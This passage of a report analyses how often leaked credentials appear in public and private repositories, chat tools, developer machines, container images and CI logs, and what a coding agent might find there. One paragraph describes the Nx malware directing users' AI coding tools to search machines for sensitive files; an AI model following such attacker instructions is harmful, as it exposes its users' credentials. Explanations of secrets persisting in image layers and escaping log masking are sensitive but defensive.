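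GitGuardian mentions the new detectors, explaining that some secrets it would once have labelled generic now count as specific. It adds that modern programs use more outside services, each with its own key. Relabelling a secret leaves the total unchanged, but a new detector can also raise the total by finding secrets that the company used to miss. The effect on the trend depends on whether GitGuardian also ran the new detectors on older commits. It says that it used the "updated pipeline" for the whole period, but explains this only in terms of false positives. For some detectors, a fair comparison may be impossible. If a secret counts only when it was live at its first appearance, nobody can now run that test for a key from 2021.

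Some of the 34% increase may therefore come from better detection. This would not change the main conclusion, because if the true increase were smaller, secrets per commit would have fallen by more than 6%.

### Keys for AI services

GitGuardian's press release and report emphasize keys for AI services, such as those that let a program send requests to a language model. The company found 1,275,105 of them in 2025, 81% more than the year before. They made up about 4.5% of all new secrets, up from about 3.3%. Their growth accounted for roughly 8% of the year's increase in new secrets, and without it the total would still have risen by about 31%.

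A rise of this size is unsurprising for young products. The Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known only in early 2025, and GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys that year. The fastest-growing type of leaked key belonged to OpenRouter, a service that lets a program switch between many companies' language models. Leaks also rose steeply for services that supply models with search results or web pages, by 1,255% for Brave Search and 796% for Firecrawl. GitGuardian concludes, plausibly, that a program with one AI model soon needs a network of other services, each with its own key. The company does not compare the leaks with the number of people using each service, so the figures don't show that developers handle AI keys more carelessly than other keys.

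GitGuardian also changed its detection of AI secrets as its count of them grew. It says that the new detectors included many for AI services, "80% more than in 2024", which is almost exactly the growth in AI secrets. The match may be a coincidence, and it is unclear whether the 80% refers to all AI detectors or only to those added that year. The company's other figures for AI secrets are also hard to reconcile. It attributes 3.4% of the secrets found by specific detectors to AI services, which would be about 540,000, less than half of its total of 1,275,105 AI secrets. The total may include generic secrets that the company's classifier assigned to AI, but GitGuardian doesn't explain how it calculated the number.

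Keys for some of the related services give access to more than an AI account. Supabase, for example, hosts databases and is popular for programs that people build with AI help. GitGuardian counted more than 248,600 occurrences of Supabase keys, an increase of 992%. Depending on its scope, such a key could open an online shop's customer records, as in the checkout example, while a leaked key for a search service mostly lets a stranger run up the owner's bill.

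### What GitHub blocks

GitHub's push protection checks commits during a push and refuses them if it recognises a secret, before they reach a public repository. According to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023), the developer then sees a message with the type of secret, its location and instructions for removing it. The developer can override the block, for instance by declaring the string a test credential. GitHub blocks only types of secret with few false positives, because developers who see false alarms learn to dismiss them.

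In February 2024, GitHub switched this protection on by default for public repositories. At the time, its scanner covered more than 200 types of token from over 180 providers, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) reports one recent addition. Because the list keeps growing, GitHub's own time series may have some of the same problems as GitGuardian's.

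GitGuardian's data show the effect of the change. Leaks of OpenAI keys and one kind of GitHub key, both of which have a fixed prefix, fell sharply afterwards. Passwords for MySQL and MongoDB databases have no fixed prefix, and GitGuardian saw no significant reduction in leaks of them. Leaks of Google API keys rose even though those keys have a prefix. Cybernews lists Google keys, database connection strings and private keys among the types that the default protection doesn't block.

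According to GitHub's latest figures, from October 2026, push protection stops about 30% of newly detected secrets from entering a repository's history. GitHub finds the other 70% only after they have been exposed. These figures exclude secrets that its scanner never recognises, so the share of all secrets that push protection stops must be lower.

Truffle Security's results fit the 30% fairly well. The company estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which recognisable credentials reach public code, and that 51.8% of the secrets still live have a form that the protection doesn't recognise. So if 100 secrets get through, about 48 have a recognisable form, and push protection must have stopped another 48, or about a third of the original 148. The calculation is rough, since Truffle Security's collection contains only live secrets and includes many from before 2024. It still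 gives the 30% some support, because the two companies used different data and Truffle Security, which sells a competing scanner, has little reason to overstate how well GitHub's protection works.

GitHub's totals are harder to compare with GitGuardian's. GitHub wrote in April 2025 that more than 39 million secrets had leaked across the site in 2024, almost twice GitGuardian's revised count for the year. It did not define the figure, which may include private repositories. In October 2026 it said that a new secret appears in publicly visible code roughly every two seconds, or about 16 million a year, compared with GitGuardian's 28.6 million. A twofold difference between scanners is not surprising, given how differently nine of them performed on the same repositories in the test by Basak and colleagues.

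GitHub cites that test in its own favour, noting that its scanner had the highest precision and denying that it finds fewer secrets than the alternatives. But in the same test, the scanner found less than half as many unique secrets as Gitleaks. Although the scanner has changed since then, the study doesn't support GitHub's denial.

GitHub is now trying to improve its detection of passwords and other generic secrets. Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) reports that regular expressions pick out candidates and a small language model scores each one from the file path, the variable names and the surrounding code. In a test on public code, precision was 13% higher and recall 19% higher than with GitHub's previous system, which used a large language model. The published results give only these improvements, not the precision or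 recall itself. Before training, GitHub grouped near-duplicates so that none could appear in both the training and test data, which avoids the error that Soltaniani and Ghafari found in other detectors.

The new model checks a batch of candidates in less than two milliseconds, fast enough to run while a developer waits for a push. GitHub expects it could more than double the number of secrets that push protection stops. Havens (2026), in *Secret protection must scale with software*, argues that tools that help developers write more software should also do more to protect it. For now, GitHub plans to offer the extended blocking only to organisations that pay for its security product. Individual users of its AI assistant Copilot can run the same check, but must start it themselves before they push. In GitGuardian's first report, which covered 2020, 85% of the leaks were in developers' personal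 repositories.

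## Private repositories, workplace tools and developer machines

The counts so far come from public code. Coding agents mostly work elsewhere, in a company's private repositories, on a developer's own computer, or on a continuous integration (CI) runner, which is a machine that automatically builds and tests code after each change. Leaked secrets could be more or less common in these places than in public code. Companies often have code reviews and protected storage for secrets, which many hobby projects lack. But developers may take less care when they expect only colleagues to see the code. Private code also runs businesses, so it needs more secrets.

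### Internal repositories

In 2025, GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. So about one in three internal repositories where an agent might start work would contain a secret somewhere.

GitGuardian doesn't say in the 2026 edition whose internal repositories these are. A year earlier, it gave the share as 35% of its customers' private repositories, so the newer figure almost certainly comes from customers too. Companies that pay for a secrets scanner aren't typical, but it is hard to know whether they leak more or less than others. Some probably buy one after a leak, and others because they were already careful. Outsiders can't check the figure because they can't see the code.

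The two percentages may also cover different periods. When a company signs up, GitGuardian scans every commit and branch in its repositories, so a secret from 2015 counts the same as one from last week, even if a developer has since deleted it from the file. It is unclear whether the 5.6% for public repositories also includes secrets from earlier years.

Public GitHub also has many small, new projects. According to GitGuardian, more than half of the developers active there in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners' exercises often don't connect to anything that needs a password. A fairer comparison would match repositories by age, size and the number of outside services they use, but neither edition includes one.

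False alarms could also inflate the internal share. In the 2025 edition, GitGuardian classed 74.4% of the secrets in private repositories as generic, compared with 58% in public ones, and it accepted a false positive rate of about 20% for its generic detectors. Even if every affected repository had contained only one finding, though, removing the false ones would have lowered the share only from 35% to about 30%.

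Private repositories very probably contain secrets more often than public ones, but the sixfold difference doesn't measure how much more careless developers are in private. The ratio also changes between editions. It was about eight in the 2025 edition, and is given as nine on that edition's web page. For an agent, the rate itself matters more than the cause of the difference, and 32.2% is the better guide if the agent works for the kind of company that buys GitGuardian's product.

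Private repositories also contain a different mix of secrets. Generic passwords made up 24% of the generic secrets in private repositories and 9% in public ones. Given the shares of generic secrets above, that is about 18% of all secrets in private repositories and 5% in public ones. Connection strings for Microsoft SQL Server, a database that many companies use, made up 10% of the specific secrets in private repositories and less than 0.5% of the secrets on public GitHub. The database password in the checkout example is therefore much more typical of private code than the Google keys that were most common in the study by Meli and colleagues.

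GitGuardian also reports AWS keys in 8% of private repositories and 1.5% of public ones. These are probably percentages of the specific secrets, not of repositories, because otherwise a third of the public repositories with any secret would contain an AWS key.

Some internal repositories contain other organisations' secrets. In October 2025, a criminal group copied data from 28,000 repositories on a server that the software company Red Hat used for consulting work. According to GitGuardian, the data included API keys and database credentials, and the theft affected about 800 organisations. The attackers claimed to have used the credentials to enter customers' systems. An agent helping a consultant with one project could come across a client's password in a repository like these.

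### Chat and ticket tools

People also paste secrets into messages, for instance when a colleague needs database access during an outage. GitGuardian scans several workplace tools for its customers, including Slack (chat), Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (internal documentation). It groups all the places where the same secret appears into one incident, so an incident is roughly a unique secret. In 2025, 28% of the incidents it recorded were found only in these tools, 68% only in code, and 4% in both.

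A company that scans only its code would miss the 28%. The true share could be higher, because the measured share depends on how many customers have connected their chat and ticket tools to the scanner. GitGuardian noted in its 2025 edition that the number of secrets it found in these tools grew quickly as customers connected more of them.

GitGuardian suggests the overlap is small because companies keep secrets in protected storage and out of their code, but employees then share the same secrets in messages. This is plausible, though protected storage doesn't reliably keep secrets out of code. In a sample of 2,584 public repositories that fetched secrets from such storage, 132 (5.1%) leaked at least one secret in 2024. The rate for all public repositories was 4.6%, but GitGuardian warns against comparing the rates directly because many public repositories never handle secrets.

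The 2025 edition also estimates how common secrets are within each tool. GitGuardian found them in 2.4% of Slack channels and 0.5% of Confluence spaces, or about 36 of the average customer's 1,500 channels and two of its 400 spaces. For Jira, the report gives a figure of 6.1% of tickets, which GitGuardian (2025) repeated when it announced the report. However, the same table counts Jira by project, with an average of 150 per customer, and the accompanying chart gives the share of "sources" with an incident. The 6.1% is therefore probably a share of projects, or about nine per customer. If 6.1% of tickets contained a secret, an agent working through a list of tickets would find one about every 16 tickets, but if the figure refers to projects, it could read hundreds without finding any.

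GitGuardian's 2026 edition rates 56.7% of the incidents found only in workplace tools as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. (Its summary calls the former "13% more likely" to be critical, but the difference is 13 percentage points, which makes them about 30% more likely.)

GitGuardian's *Prioritize incidents* describes two ratings that customers see. One is a severity level, which the software assigns by going down a list of rules and applying the first that fits. If a secret appears in several places, the highest level counts. GitGuardian says the 15 default rules consider factors such as the type of secret, whether it is live and whether the public can see it. Customers can rewrite these rules or set the level by hand, so "critical" may mean different things at different companies. The other rating is a risk score from 0 to 100 from a machine-learning model, which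 also considers factors such as whether the secret is in a test file. The 2026 edition doesn't state which rating produced the two percentages, but the chart's title refers to severity, which suggests it was the severity level.

It is also unclear how GitGuardian treated incidents without a rating. GitGuardian (2023) reported that the automatic rules covered 83% of incidents at that time. The main factors that the company names for the default rules do not include a secret's scope, so a live cloud key could rank as critical even if its owner had limited it to reading a single folder.

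GitGuardian attributes the higher share in workplace tools to urgent troubleshooting and to the lack of the reviews that most code goes through. Another likely reason is that code contains many test credentials, whereas someone who sends a colleague a password usually means it to work. A secret in a chat message is therefore probably more useful to whoever finds it than one in a source file. An agent may come across a secret without searching for one, because if a developer asks it to fix the problem in a ticket, it will normally read the ticket and its comments.

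### Secrets on developer machines and CI runners

A developer's computer holds many secrets that never enter a repository. GitGuardian (2026) lists .env files, terminal command history, build output and AI tool logs among the places where they accumulate. Others are in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to every program it starts. An agent can read these variables by accident, for instance by running a command that prints them.

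Researchers rarely get to examine such machines, but an attack in November 2025 gave them data on thousands. The attackers published altered versions of more than 700 packages on npm, the registry where JavaScript developers download ready-made components. Machines that installed one of these packages ran a hidden program that collected secrets and posted them in public GitHub repositories.

The campaign is known as Shai-Hulud 2. GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of the repositories with stolen data. The malware had used TruffleHog to search for secrets and had flagged about 339,000 unique strings. Many were false alarms, including some from the malware's own code. GitGuardian checked the strings with its own detectors and scanned the stolen environment variables. It found 33,185 unique secrets, which occurred 294,842 times and came from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets were still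 live when GitGuardian tested them.

Dividing these totals by the number of machines gives about 42 occurrences, 4.8 unique secrets and 0.54 live secrets per machine. GitGuardian's own chart shows how unevenly they were spread:

| Secrets on the machine | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 3,869 | 56% |
| 10–20 | 1,040 | 15% |
| 20–50 | 857 | 12% |
| 50–100 | 772 | 11% |
| more than 100 | 405 | 6% |

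The text of the 2026 edition gives the share of machines with more than 10 secrets as about 30%, but its web page gives 44%. The chart supports 44%, and the 30% figure fits the share of machines with more than 20 secrets.

More than half of the machines are in the lowest group, which includes machines with no secrets. But even if every machine had held the smallest number in its group, the average would be 18, nearly four times the 4.8. One reason for the difference is that the total of 33,185 includes each secret only once, no matter how many machines held it. If ten CI runners use the same token, the total rises by only one. The 4.8 is therefore a lower limit for the average number of different secrets on a machine. Another possible reason is that the chart counts copies of a secret on the same machine separately, but GitGuardian doesn't say whether it does.

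Likewise, the average of 0.54 live secrets per machine doesn't mean that every second machine held one. One machine with 20 live secrets and 36 with none would give the same average. The spread matters more to an agent than the average, because it would find little on many machines but could find access to dozens of systems on a few. In *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech*, Cabra describes a single automated test job at a financial company with 18 different secrets in its environment variables, including AWS credentials, Slack tokens and a GitLab token. At least one, a key for Google's cloud platform, still worked three days after the attack became public. Cabra works for Entro, which sells tools for managing such credentials.

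GitGuardian presents the data as showing how many secrets are on a typical developer workstation, but 59% of the machines were CI runners. The company doesn't publish separate secret counts for runners and personal computers, so the data can't show how many are on a typical workstation. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, attributes only 23% of infections to developers' machines, well below the 41% that GitGuardian's figure implies. The two companies probably counted different things. A runner may install the same package many times a day, so runners get more weight if each installation counts as an infection than if each machine is counted once. Many runners are also temporary containers, so it's hard to define one machine. In both analyses, most of the stolen data came from automated systems.

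GitGuardian's 2026 edition adds that each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Its original analysis mentions eight locations but doesn't place them on one machine, and describes how the malware used one victim's GitHub token to post another victim's data, which copied the same tokens into many repositories. Some of the duplication therefore comes from the attack rather than from developers' habits. The attack also skewed the types of live secret found. GitHub tokens made up 1,071 of the 3,760 (28%), but the malware needed a working GitHub token to post its findings and included that token in the stolen data.

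### How far the figures apply to other machines

The infected machines are not a random sample, because they all installed JavaScript packages during a few days in November. Wiz traced more than 60% of infections to two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI. Both make tools for working with APIs, so their users may hold more API keys than other developers. Cabra linked the stolen data to 1,195 organisations, more than half of them technology companies. An agent would probably find fewer secrets on the laptop of someone who doesn't write software, such as an accountant.

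However, the malware missed some of the secrets on these machines. Its search of local files ran in only about two thirds of cases, and its collection of secrets from cloud platforms failed almost everywhere. It also didn't search the folders where AI agents and code editors store their data. For these reasons GitGuardian calls its numbers "very conservative", though the company sells protection for developers' machines. TruffleHog's test results also suggest an undercount, since it found only about half of the unique secrets in the test by Basak and colleagues. A machine in the lowest group may have held few secrets, or the malware may have searched very little of it.

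The number of live secrets has some independent support. Wiz examined more than 30,000 repositories and found up to 400,000 unique strings, of which the malware's scanner had verified about 2.5%, or roughly 10,000. More than half of those were login tokens that expire quickly, which leaves fewer than 5,000. GitGuardian's count of 3,760 is in the same range, although GitGuardian tested the secrets later, when some owners had already revoked theirs. No outside analysis has confirmed the number of secrets per machine. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports that the malware created several repositories for some developers, so the number of repositories isn't a reliable count of machines.

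The first Shai-Hulud attack, in September 2025, provides too little data for a useful average. The attackers sent part of the stolen data to a web address that accepted only 100 requests, and in *Shai-Hulud*, ramimac (2025) could confirm only 36 of the original repositories with stolen data.

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. This attack provides more evidence about personal computers than Shai-Hulud 2. GitGuardian found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, Apple's desktop and laptop system, whereas most of the machines in Shai-Hulud 2 ran Linux. Datadog Security Labs reports that the first phase leaked more than 2,000 unique secrets. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports a leak of over a thousand live GitHub tokens, dozens of other live credentials and about 20,000 additional files.

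Those files contained surprisingly few live secrets, given that the malware was searching for sensitive data. SecurityWeek quotes Wiz as finding fewer than 100 unique ones in all 20,000 files, or less than one per 200. The files in Wiz's sample came from 225 users, so on average there was less than one live secret for every two users, not counting the GitHub tokens that the malware collected separately. This is close to the 0.54 from Shai-Hulud 2, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the Shai-Hulud 2 figure includes such tokens.

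The number of credentials found to be working also depends on the day they are tested. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that almost 80% of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked on the evening of 29 August. A day later, after GitHub had revoked many of them, about 5% did.

The attackers used some of the tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, or about 14 per account. Each repository could contain further secrets. Counting the secrets on a machine therefore understates what someone could reach from it, because a single GitHub token may give access to many repositories that were never on the machine.

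The Nx malware also instructed AI tools that developers had installed to search the machine for sensitive files. SecurityWeek reports that roughly half of the victims had such a tool and that the tools delivered data in less than a quarter of cases. Wiz adds that the AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped the search. The success rate can't be used to predict how often an agent would come across a secret during ordinary work, because these tools dated from mid-2025 and were following an attacker's instructions. But the successful cases show that the agents could already read such files with the access their users had given them for programming.

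## Container images

Developers often run programs in containers, isolated environments that each start from an image. Docker is the best-known software for this, and Docker Hub is the largest registry, a site that stores images for others to download. Secrets can be harder to notice in an image than in a repository, because GitHub shows a project's files in the browser, while an image contains a whole file system that its creator rarely looks through.

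### How an image keeps a deleted file

To make an image, a developer writes a list of build instructions called a Dockerfile. It begins by naming an existing image to build on, such as one that already contains the Python programming language. Docker then runs the remaining instructions in order and saves each one's file changes as a new layer. When someone starts a container, Docker stacks the layers, and programs inside it can access only the combined result.

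Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* describes how a deleted token can remain in an image. A program needs private components from npm, so the developer keeps an access token in a settings file called .npmrc. One build instruction copies the file into the image, and the next downloads the components and deletes the file. The deletion is recorded in a later layer and only hides the file, which remains in the earlier one. A running container shows no .npmrc, but anyone who downloads the image can unpack the earlier layer and read the token. Docker has a feature that makes a secret available to a single build step without saving it, but fewer developers use it because it is harder to set up.

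Each image also has a small settings file, which includes the environment variables that the Dockerfile sets. Values that a developer supplies only for the build can end up there too. An outsider can download this file without downloading the layers.

An agent's access therefore depends on where it runs. Inside a running container, it can read the environment variables and the final files, but not the deleted .npmrc. On a developer's machine, it could export the image with an ordinary Docker command and unpack every layer. The large scans search layers separately, so they may overstate what an agent inside a container would find.

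### A study of 337,171 images

The most thorough academic count is *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023), which uses data collected in 2022. Docker Hub offers no complete list of its images, so the team searched it for the names of common technologies and of protocols that industrial devices use. They took one image, usually the newest, from each collection the search returned.

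They also scanned all IPv4 addresses and found 8,076 other registries that let anyone download images. Five days later, about 2,400 fewer responded. The missing ones had all offered the same single image, so they may have been another research project's decoys. To avoid overloading the registries, the team downloaded at most 250 megabytes of randomly chosen layers from each one per scan. The whole collection contained 337,171 images with 1.6 million distinct layers.

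The team searched the layers and settings with patterns from Meli and colleagues and from TruffleHog, and found about 14 million matches. The most frequent, AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, appeared 291,949 times in 20,497 layers. It has the form of an AWS access key ID but is a made-up key from a software library's documentation, which creators copy into their images whenever they install the library.

Dahlmanns and colleagues filtered out such strings. For API keys, they used filters for words and character runs much like those of Meli and colleagues, plus one for fragments that occurred far more often than average. They also dropped rules that looked only for a service's name followed by a string of a certain length. For private keys, they rejected text that was not a complete key, keys on a public list of known test keys, and keys in folders where software libraries usually keep their tests.

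For cloud services, 2,880 of 74,460 distinct strings in files survived (4%), compared with 67 of 84 in environment variables (80%). Documentation and test files contain many sample keys, whereas a developer who sets a variable usually wants the program to use it. A string that looks like a key is therefore much more likely to be real in an agent's environment variables than in a random file, although most of the surviving secrets were in files.

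After filtering, 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets remained, in 28,621 images (8.5%). The team calls these counts close to a lower bound. None of the patterns covered ordinary passwords.

The share was 9.0% on Docker Hub and 6.3% on the other registries. Dahlmanns and colleagues suggest that people who run their own registry may understand security better. The download limit is a simpler explanation. The team searched fewer than half of the distinct layers it had found on the other registries, so it would have missed any secret in the rest.

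The paper reports secrets in 9.0% of Docker Hub images overall, but in 7.2% of the images found only by the general search terms and 6.2% of those found only by the industrial terms. This is hard to explain, because the figures are consistent only if roughly half of the few images found by both searches contained secrets, which the paper doesn't mention.

### Private keys in use

Like Meli and colleagues, Dahlmanns and colleagues chose not to test the API secrets. For private keys, they could look for evidence of use without logging in anywhere. Anyone with a private key can calculate its matching public key. When a computer opens an encrypted connection to a server, the server presents its public key and proves that it holds the private one. If that public key matches a leaked private key, the server must be using the leaked key.

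The team compared the leaked keys with Censys, a database of regular scans of the whole Internet. In October 2022, 275,269 hosts (computers reachable over the Internet) were using 740 of them. Most of these hosts were websites, 213,573 of which shared 515 keys. The number of affected hosts grew from 243,419 over the 15 months of data.

The 740 keys are 1.4% of those the team found. Others may also have been in use, since the scan couldn't detect servers inside company networks or keys that people use to log in.

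A match also doesn't show that the server got its key from the image. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, repeated the comparison with newer images and found 200,262 hosts using 583 keys. About 80,000 of those hosts used one of two keys built into network devices from Huawei and Ubee. Another 17,500 used a default key that a provider of messaging software shipped and expected customers to replace. These hosts are insecure, but the three keys account for almost half the total. Many of the matching keys for SSH, the usual program for remote login, came from a public collection of known bad keys, which someone had presumably put in an image. The older study had removed many known test keys, which may be why it found only 240 hosts using leaked SSH keys, compared with 99,853 in the newer one.

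Most of these keys give less access than an API key or a password. The largest group in the 2023 study was in the folder where an SSH server stores the key that proves its identity. Installing the server creates such a key automatically, and about 30% of the private keys came from layers where this happened. Anyone with the key can impersonate the server and may be able to intercept its traffic, but cannot use the key to log in. An agent that found one while fixing a program would gain little. A key in /root/.ssh would be more useful, because people normally store their own login keys there.

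The 3,158 API secrets, including 1,213 for AWS, are only 6% of the total but probably matter more for an agent's access. Image creators had usually copied them to the images with their own files, most often in the application's own folder, where an agent would be working.

### Exposed servers and the distance from production

In 2025, GitGuardian scanned thousands of company servers that anyone could read without logging in. Some were Docker registries, and others ran GitLab, which companies can install on their own machines to host code. The scan found about 80,000 secrets, and about 10,000 of them still worked. It found at least one secret in 12% of the GitLab repositories and 18% of the Docker images.

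GitGuardian concludes that a secret is more likely to be live the closer it is to production, meaning the systems that customers actually use. Images are closer than source code because companies run them directly. The company supports this with three types of secret:

| | GitLab servers | Docker registries |
|---|---|---|
| All secrets | 57,000, 12% live | 23,000, 15% live |
| Cloud credentials | 1,200, 47% live | 800, 60% live |
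| Credentials for code hosting | 930, 2% live | 130, 40% live |
| Credentials for data storage | 3,100, 4% live | 1,000, 32% live |
| Everything else (calculated) | about 52,000, 12% live | about 21,000, 12% live |

The differences within the three types are large, but together these types make up less than a tenth of the secrets. Among the rest, the live share was about the same on the GitLab servers and in the images. Many of those secrets are generic, which scanners usually can't test. Assuming only specific secrets could be tested, the difference is still small, with about 34% of them live on the GitLab servers and 38% in the images.

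Even where the difference is large, distance from production may not be the cause, because the images and the repositories came from different owners. A fair test would compare a company's images with the code it built them from. Repositories also keep old commits, so revoked secrets could accumulate there. The 4% for data storage could also be partly due to the scanner being unable to reach databases inside company networks.

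The summary of the same report makes the stronger claim that secrets on these servers were three to four times more likely to be live. The body of the report instead gives this ratio for how often secrets leak compared with public GitHub, so the summary is probably a mistake. The ratio is high even for leaks, since 12% and 18% are about two and three times the 5.6% of public repositories.

The claim about production is plausible for cloud credentials, where the numbers are reasonably large and an outsider can test the keys, but it isn't a general rule.

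The 60% still matters for an agent, which should expect a cloud credential it finds in a company's image to work. Closing the registry to the public doesn't disable the key, and GitGuardian found that some credentials still worked afterwards.

### Newer scans of Docker Hub

In late 2024, GitGuardian scanned the settings of 15 million Docker Hub images and 16 million layers. Its *Fresh From the Docks* reports more than 100,000 live secrets. Cloud Native Now gives a count of 1,179,475 unique secrets in 3.1 million images, about 21% of those scanned. GitGuardian concentrated on layers into which developers had copied files, because secrets are most likely to be there.

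About 8.5% of these secrets were live, compared with 15% in the exposed company registries. The share may be lower on Docker Hub because it also holds experiments and abandoned projects. The 2023 figure for public GitHub was about 17%, but GitGuardian tested those secrets when they first appeared, whereas an image on Docker Hub may have been there for years.

The security company Flare searched images that people uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025. In *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, Morag (2025) reports that 10,456 of them contained at least one key. About 42% of these images held five or more secrets. The findings of high or critical severity came from 205 accounts, 101 of which Flare could link to companies. Flare doesn't say how many images it searched, so we can't calculate the share that contained keys. It also doesn't say how many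 of the keys were live.

Keys for AI models were the most common type, with almost 4,000 exposed. Flare's method favoured this result, because seven of the 15 kinds of key it searched for belonged to AI services. Flare also states that 75% of developers failed to revoke their leaked keys. In the report's main text, however, it says only that about 25% removed the secret from the image within two days and that most of the keys remained valid, so the 75% may be everyone who did not remove the secret.

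Morag describes a freelance developer whose account held 70 collections of images for small businesses. They all followed the same structure, with one file containing dozens of secrets, usually for the customer's AWS account, database and OpenAI account. One company had put a GitHub token in an image's published settings, which gave full control over the company's code, including the ability to delete its repositories. Morag often traced such leaks to an .env file that a developer had included when copying the whole project folder into the image.

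Pagani and Ivanov, of the security company Binarly, selected more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, including popular ones and those of large companies and their developers. They searched every version of every image in these accounts and found 98,816 unique strings in a recognisable format for secrets. More than 50,000 of these were login tokens from seven files of application data. The team confirmed that 199 of the secrets still worked, but the true number is probably higher because they could test only some types. One of the working secrets gave administrator access to 27 organisations' accounts with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers.

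Testing secrets later also misses those that worked only briefly. Pagani and Ivanov found temporary tokens that CI runners had copied into images during the build. In some cases the runner published the image before its job ended, so for a short time anyone could have used the token. By the time a scanner finds such a token, it has usually expired, but the next build publishes a new one.

The pair also collected 695,376 generic candidates and trained a small language model to classify them. They ran it without network access so that it could not try out the credentials. The training labels came from a larger model, which classified 14.5% of 10,983 selected candidates as real. The selection was meant to cover many kinds of string, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole collection.

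### Why the shares differ

The share of images with secrets ranges from 8.5% to 76.9%:

| Scan | Images | Share with secrets | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues (2022 data) | 337,171 | 8.5% | private keys and API secrets left after filtering |
| GitGuardian, exposed registries (2025) | about 229,000 (calculated) | 18% | specific and generic secrets |
| GitGuardian, Docker Hub (late 2024) | 15 million | about 21% | secrets in settings and selected layers |
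| Cybernews (2023), as reported by Paganini (2023), in *Thousands of secrets lurk in app images on Docker Hub* | 10,178 | 54% | secrets, including some harmless API keys |
| Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* | 52,895 | 76.9% | every string that TruffleHog flagged |

The highest figure, 4.9 million strings flagged by TruffleHog, consists almost entirely of false alarms. Kapelinski and colleagues scanned the images with the most downloads, including downloads of images built on them. They classified a random sample of 1,100 flagged strings by hand and found three plausible credentials. About 60% of the sample were checksums (strings for detecting damaged files) and other operating system data. In Wang and colleagues' sample from code-hosting sites, up to 3.4% of TruffleHog's findings were genuine,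 about ten times the share in images. Images probably have a lower share because they contain an operating system and many libraries, along with their test keys and documentation.

Three credentials are too few to estimate how many images contain a real one. The paper's breakdown by severity also lists 2,209 of TruffleHog's findings as critical, a level the researchers' software assigns only to secrets verified as live. But the paper doesn't discuss these findings and leaves verification to future work. If they are genuine, they make up 0.04% of the total, and some may be copies of the same secret.

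Filtering explains much of the gap between 8.5% and 76.9%. Without it, the AWS documentation key alone would have added thousands of images to the 2023 count. GitGuardian also counts passwords and other generic secrets, which Dahlmanns and colleagues left out. Including them probably raises GitGuardian's share but also produces more false alarms.

The scans also covered different images. The leaking images among the 10,178 in the Cybernews scan had more than 132 billion downloads in total, so the scan must have covered many of the most popular images. Popular images contain a lot of standard software. TruffleHog flagged 86.9% of Docker's official images and 76.9% of those from other publishers, but this difference is weak evidence that official images leak more real secrets.

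Shared layers can also cause one leaked secret to be counted many times. If a developer builds 50 images on one that contains a password, a scan can report 50 affected images but only one unique secret. GitGuardian's Docker Hub scan found 2.6 affected images for every unique secret. Dahlmanns and colleagues limited this effect by taking one image from each collection. They could trace only 114 secrets with several owners to a shared base image.

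The 18% from exposed registries is probably the closest available figure for an agent that works with a company's own images. It may be too high for the average company, since one that leaves its registry unprotected may also be careless with its secrets. It also includes secrets that may no longer work, and none of these scans reports the share of images with at least one live secret.

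## Build logs

A CI runner builds and tests a program, and often publishes the result. On GitHub, developers describe these steps in a workflow, a file in the repository that GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, runs. Moriconi, Durieux and colleagues explain in *GHALogs* that each job starts on a fresh virtual machine and that the runner logs everything the steps print. Developers mostly open the log when a build has failed, and an agent repairing the build will open it too.

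Runners need secrets because builds often use other services. Publishing a container image requires a registry password, and updating a live website requires a cloud key with write access. *Ambush from All Sides* (2024) found 16,292 repositories that pass more than five credentials to their runners, roughly 5% of those it examined, including one that passed 1,418. The runner receives these credentials as environment variables, so attackers gain a lot by infecting it. Runners made up 59% of the machines in GitGuardian's Shai-Hulud 2 data.

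### How masking works and what it misses

Secrets end up in logs when a build step prints more than its author intended. A script may print each command before running it, including any password it contains. A program that can't reach its database may print the full address it tried, with the user name and password. Krause's *Pushed by Accident* reports that 30.3% of surveyed developers had first-hand experience of a leaked secret, and it lists workflow logs among the places where leaks happened.

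*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in Microsoft's azure-dev project that looks for requests human reviewers make repeatedly and turns them into rules for the project's coding assistant. In August 2026, the agent proposed a rule to remove credentials from web addresses before printing them in logs, and a maintainer adopted the changes after revising them.

CI services try to catch such mistakes by masking. The developer registers a secret with the service, which stores it in encrypted form and passes it to the runner. The runner then compares everything the steps print with its list of registered secrets and replaces each match with a placeholder. This works only if the printed text matches the registered text. Suppose the online shop's database password is "Tin-Otter":

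| What a step prints | What appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Tin-Otter, which the developer has registered | a placeholder |
| VGluLU90dGVy, the same password in Base64 (a common way of rewriting data as letters and digits) | VGluLU90dGVy, unless the runner also searches for this form |
| Tin-Otter, when the developer has registered only the full database address that contains it | Tin-Otter |
| Tin-Otter, copied from config.py and never registered | Tin-Otter |

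Hardcoded secrets usually belong in the last row, because a developer who has registered a secret has little reason to write it into the code as well. Masking changes only the log, so an agent that runs inside the job can still read the real values from the environment variables.

### Nine years of Travis CI logs

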